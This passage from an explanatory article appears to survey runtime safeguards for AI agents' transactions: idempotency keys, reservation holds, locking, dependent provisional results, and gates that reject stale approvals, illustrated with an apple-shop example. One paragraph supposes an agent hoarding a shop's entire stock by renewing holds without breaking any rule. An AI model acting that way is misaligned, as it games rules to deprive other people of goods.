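The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent attaches to a request. If the server receives the same number twice, it returns the first result instead of acting again. In the three workflows where the server supported the keys, every recovery succeeded. Most servers in the test ignored the keys, so across all 12 workflows the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%.

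An outbox still needs this support. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that holds tool calls until the whole task commits and records a key for each call. But the system does not pass the key to the tool, so a tool that crashes during delivery may receive the same call twice.

### Holding what other people need

A reservation prevents a transient violation by the agent, but it restricts other shoppers. If the agent reserves the last apple while it compares prices elsewhere, nobody else can buy that apple. An agent could even reserve the entire stock and reserve it again whenever the holds expire. The shop would then sell nothing, even though the agent would never break any of the shop's three rules.

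The length of the hold involves the same compromise as a payment deadline. If the hold expires after two minutes, an honest agent with a slow language model may lose its apple, but a one-hour hold lets an abandoned plan keep the apple from other customers for that long. Limiting the number of reservations would reduce hoarding but also block some large, honest orders.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured such waiting between agents. When 64 agents worked on unrelated orders, they waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task with one lock for the whole system, but not at all with separate tracking for each order. Separate tracking does not help when agents need the same order, and an agent that hangs can block the others until it times out. In a test where the frontier never advanced, all 200 transactions remained stuck.

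Letting others use provisional results shortens the wait but creates a new risk. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, one branch of a task reserves a meeting room, and another sends out invitations that name it. The system then abandons the first branch and releases the room, so the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer reserved. To prevent this, the runtime has to record that the invitations depend on the reservation and hold them until the reservation is final.

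### When the approval is out of date

A plan can pass every check and then become unacceptable before it takes effect. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, checks a supplier's certificate, applies a spending policy and confirms that a manager has approved the order. While the agent prepares the order, someone may sell the stock, revoke the certificate, change the policy or withdraw the approval.

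Checking everything again just before the commit leaves less time for a fact to change, but one still could. He and Yu therefore require the runtime to lock each fact until the order is final, or to get a guarantee from whoever controls the fact that it won't change before then. Their prototype prevented every error they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

They offer a strict version and a more permissive one. The strict version requires that everything the agent relied on is unchanged. If the price of an apple falls from 1 euro to 90 cents, the purchase fails and the agent must start again. The permissive version checks the same purchase against current facts and could accept the lower price. It guarantees that the purchase is acceptable now, although the agent's original reasons for it may no longer hold.

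Some facts keep moving and nobody can lock them. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied approvals in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns computing jobs. They counted how many correct approvals had become wrong eight simulation steps later, and found between 3.4% and 24.7%. They then added a gate that estimates how long an approval will last:

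$$\text{lifetime}\approx\frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{recent change per step}}$$

Suppose the sensor network is allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets and currently loses 6%. If the loss rate has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval should last around four steps. The gate rejects approvals older than that and uses a fallback action instead. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the system earned the same average reward as before, which suggests the gate wasn't simply rejecting nearly everything. The estimate of how long an approval lasts can still be wrong if conditions change suddenly.

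The shop's reservation avoids most of this uncertainty because it fixes both the apple and the price until it expires. If the owner approves the purchase at 1 euro, that approval still matches the shop's offer when the runtime commits. But the owner may have bought apples elsewhere in the meantime. Chen and colleagues therefore give each approval a time limit and check the owner's current intent at the commit, which works only if the owner has told the system about the change of plan.
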